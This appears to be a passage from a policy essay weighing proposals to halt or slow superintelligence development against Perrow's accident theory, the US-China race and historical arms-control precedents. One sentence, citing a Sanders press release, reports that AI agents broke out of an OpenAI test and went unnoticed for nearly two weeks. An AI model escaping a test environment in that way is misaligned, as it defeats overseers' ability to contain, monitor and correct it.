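Amodei makes a milder version of the science-first argument, in which developers delay capabilities work while the research continues. He is further from Perrow than any of the others. In November he rejected the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster, and argued that the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. Perrow thought better choices could make accidents rarer but never eliminate them.

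The Sanders bill comes closest to Perrow's verdict, since its ban on superintelligence has no exit condition. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Sanders argues that company leaders admit they do not fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control. The press release also cites the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test in July and criticizes the company for taking nearly two weeks to find out. Ignorance and carelessness are good reasons to stop for now. But researchers can remedy the ignorance and managers can remedy the carelessness, so neither justifies a permanent ban.

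To defend permanence, Sanders and Casar would need something like Perrow's claim that serious accidents would continue even with good management and good science, or they could argue that nobody should hold such power, however safe the machine. Sanders comes close to the second argument when he says that the future of humanity cannot be left to a handful of wealthy owners. That objection would still apply if alignment were solved, but it is about democracy and does not depend on how accidents happen. Even a permanent statute could be repealed by a later Congress in an ordinary vote.

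### Stopping alone

The most common objection to a halt is that a country that stops hands the lead to its rivals. President Trump made this argument to the United Nations in September 2026, when he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." MIRI largely agrees that this would happen if one country halted alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States did so, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. Even if the United States and China halted together, another country would catch up within perhaps a couple of years unless the two enforced the halt worldwide.

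They reply that both governments would prefer a joint halt if they understood the danger. A simple example shows when that is true. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, losing it at 40, a verified halt by both sides at 80, and human extinction at zero. Suppose also that if anyone builds superintelligence, there is a 30 percent chance that it kills everyone. If the rival has stopped, racing is worth 0.7 × 100, or 70, which is less than 80, so the government prefers to stop too. If the rival is racing, stopping is worth 0.7 × 40, or 28, while racing with an even chance of winning is worth 0.7 × 70 (the average of 100 and 40), or 49, so the government races.

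Either outcome can therefore last, and each side's choice depends on what it believes the other is doing. This is why so much of MIRI's draft concerns inspection. But if the government puts the risk at 5 percent, racing against a rival that has stopped is worth 95, and the government will race even if it can verify that the rival has stopped. With these values, the dividing line is a risk of 20 percent. The objection is therefore strong against a halt by a single country, but its force against a joint halt depends on how dangerous the leaders think superintelligence is. Scher and colleagues conceded that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough.

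This objection applies more strongly to the Sanders bill than to MIRI's draft, because the bill would pause American development at once and pursue international agreements afterwards. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory pause without such an agreement. Cappelletti reports that Sanders replied by recalling the nuclear treaty Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. In the same week, according to Aguirre, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, but Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. A treaty led by the United States and China needs the consent of both governments, so a declaration by 22 other countries does little to bring it closer.

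Amodei has long worried about rivals too, and writes that declining to build AI may simply put it in the hands of authoritarian powers. He proposes a slowdown as a compromise, since a country that is ahead can lose some of its lead and still be ahead. MIRI estimates that lead at about six months, which is very little time to finish a science of alignment.

### Who would hold the power

Enforcing a halt could itself do harm. Under MIRI's draft, governments would put AI chips in a limited number of facilities, monitor training runs and keep track of researchers. A council initially consisting of the United States and China would govern the arrangement. A government that wanted to control its citizens could misuse any of these powers. Perrow had a similar fear about the centralized discipline that reactors seemed to require.

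Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities, control exports of sensitive technology and restrict the publication of some nuclear research, and that several countries overseeing each other would limit abuse. This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but a much weaker one to readers who doubt it is coming, because in their view the world would accept the surveillance and gain nothing. The surveillance would also have to expand as algorithms improve, since inspectors would need to watch ever smaller clusters to enforce the same limit.

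Amodei's plan raises the opposite worry, that the companies would be policing themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown would suit a company in the lead, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose companies are also among the leaders, responded favourably. These interests are a reason to want somebody other than the companies to set the pace, particularly since Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to pause unilaterally, though they don't make the proposal wrong. Casar made the same point about self-policing when he said that no other industry works by voluntary commitments based on each firm's own tolerance for risk.

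### The cost of delay

Amodei also makes the case against stopping. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a halt of several decades would lead to a great many deaths that AI could have prevented, and more the longer it lasted.

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement gives up beneficial capabilities. They would limit the loss by keeping existing models in use and allowing new ones for specific purposes. How much benefit this preserves depends on whether medical research needs general-purpose AI better than today's. They also concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race. They prefer to prepare for a longer pause because nobody knows how hard alignment is and governments would need time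 for other problems, such as unemployment and the concentration of power.

This part of their case is open to dispute. A halt that governments must renew every few years, after reviewing the science, would protect people nearly as well in the early years and would make it harder to forget the patients waiting for cures. But each renewal would give an impatient government a chance to leave. Amodei's slowdown would delay cures less than any of the bans, but it would also protect people less. If nobody can align a superintelligence, building one a year later would only postpone the disaster.

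### Technologies that people gave up

Maas, who applied Perrow's theory to AI in 2018, disputes the idea that no society gives up a powerful technology once someone knows how to build it. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), a study of technological restraint, he argues that people have slowed or renounced more technologies than many assume. Such cases are easy to miss because technologies that were never built leave little trace. But companies and governments drop many projects because they are expensive or useless, and those projects are weak evidence that people can renounce something they badly want.

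Nuclear weapons are a better test, since states badly want them and Perrow would have abandoned them. South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had completed six bombs by the end of the 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk ordered engineers to dismantle them, and the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. De Klerk revealed the programme publicly only in 1993, and international inspectors then checked the account against South Africa's records and its remaining uranium.

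South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, as Perrow recommended, but fear of accidents played little part. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government wanted to escape its international isolation. Some historians add that white leaders did not want to pass the bombs on to a government led by the African National Congress. In the terms of Perrow's chart, the cost of going without the weapons had fallen below the cost of keeping them.

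Ukraine shows how giving up weapons can become less attractive again. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet nuclear warheads on their territory, although Moscow kept operational control. All three had sent the warheads to Russia by 1996. In return, Ukraine received assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia violated them in 2014 and again in 2022. Governments now considering whether to give up a military advantage have almost certainly noticed those violations.

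Nine countries still have nuclear weapons. Together they hold roughly 12,000 warheads, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, so as a group they have reduced their arsenals without giving them up. The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 eliminated a class of land-based missiles, with each side carrying out inspections on the other's territory, but left both countries with thousands of other warheads. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. For AI, the treaty is a precedent for bitter rivals verifying a limit on a dangerous technology, but not for their abandoning it.

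Biological weapons show how hard a ban can be to verify. The United States renounced them in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned them for all its members. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and a weapons laboratory looks much like any other. Large clusters of AI chips are easier to find because they use so much electricity, but forbidden research on algorithms might be as easy to hide as the Soviet work.

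None of these governments acted mainly for Perrow's reason. Germany came closer when it closed its reactors after an accident in another country, and it had other sources of electricity. The biologists who stopped work on mirror life gave up something that did not yet exist and few people wanted.

Superintelligence also does not exist yet, which makes it similar to the bombs that countries decided not to build. Sweden studied nuclear weapons seriously for two decades after the Second World War and had the industry to make them, but abandoned the idea in the 1960s. Its armed forces had never depended on such weapons, so they had nothing to give up. If a government ever comes to rely on superintelligence for its defence, it will be in the position of the nine nuclear powers, none of which has given up its weapons as South Africa did.
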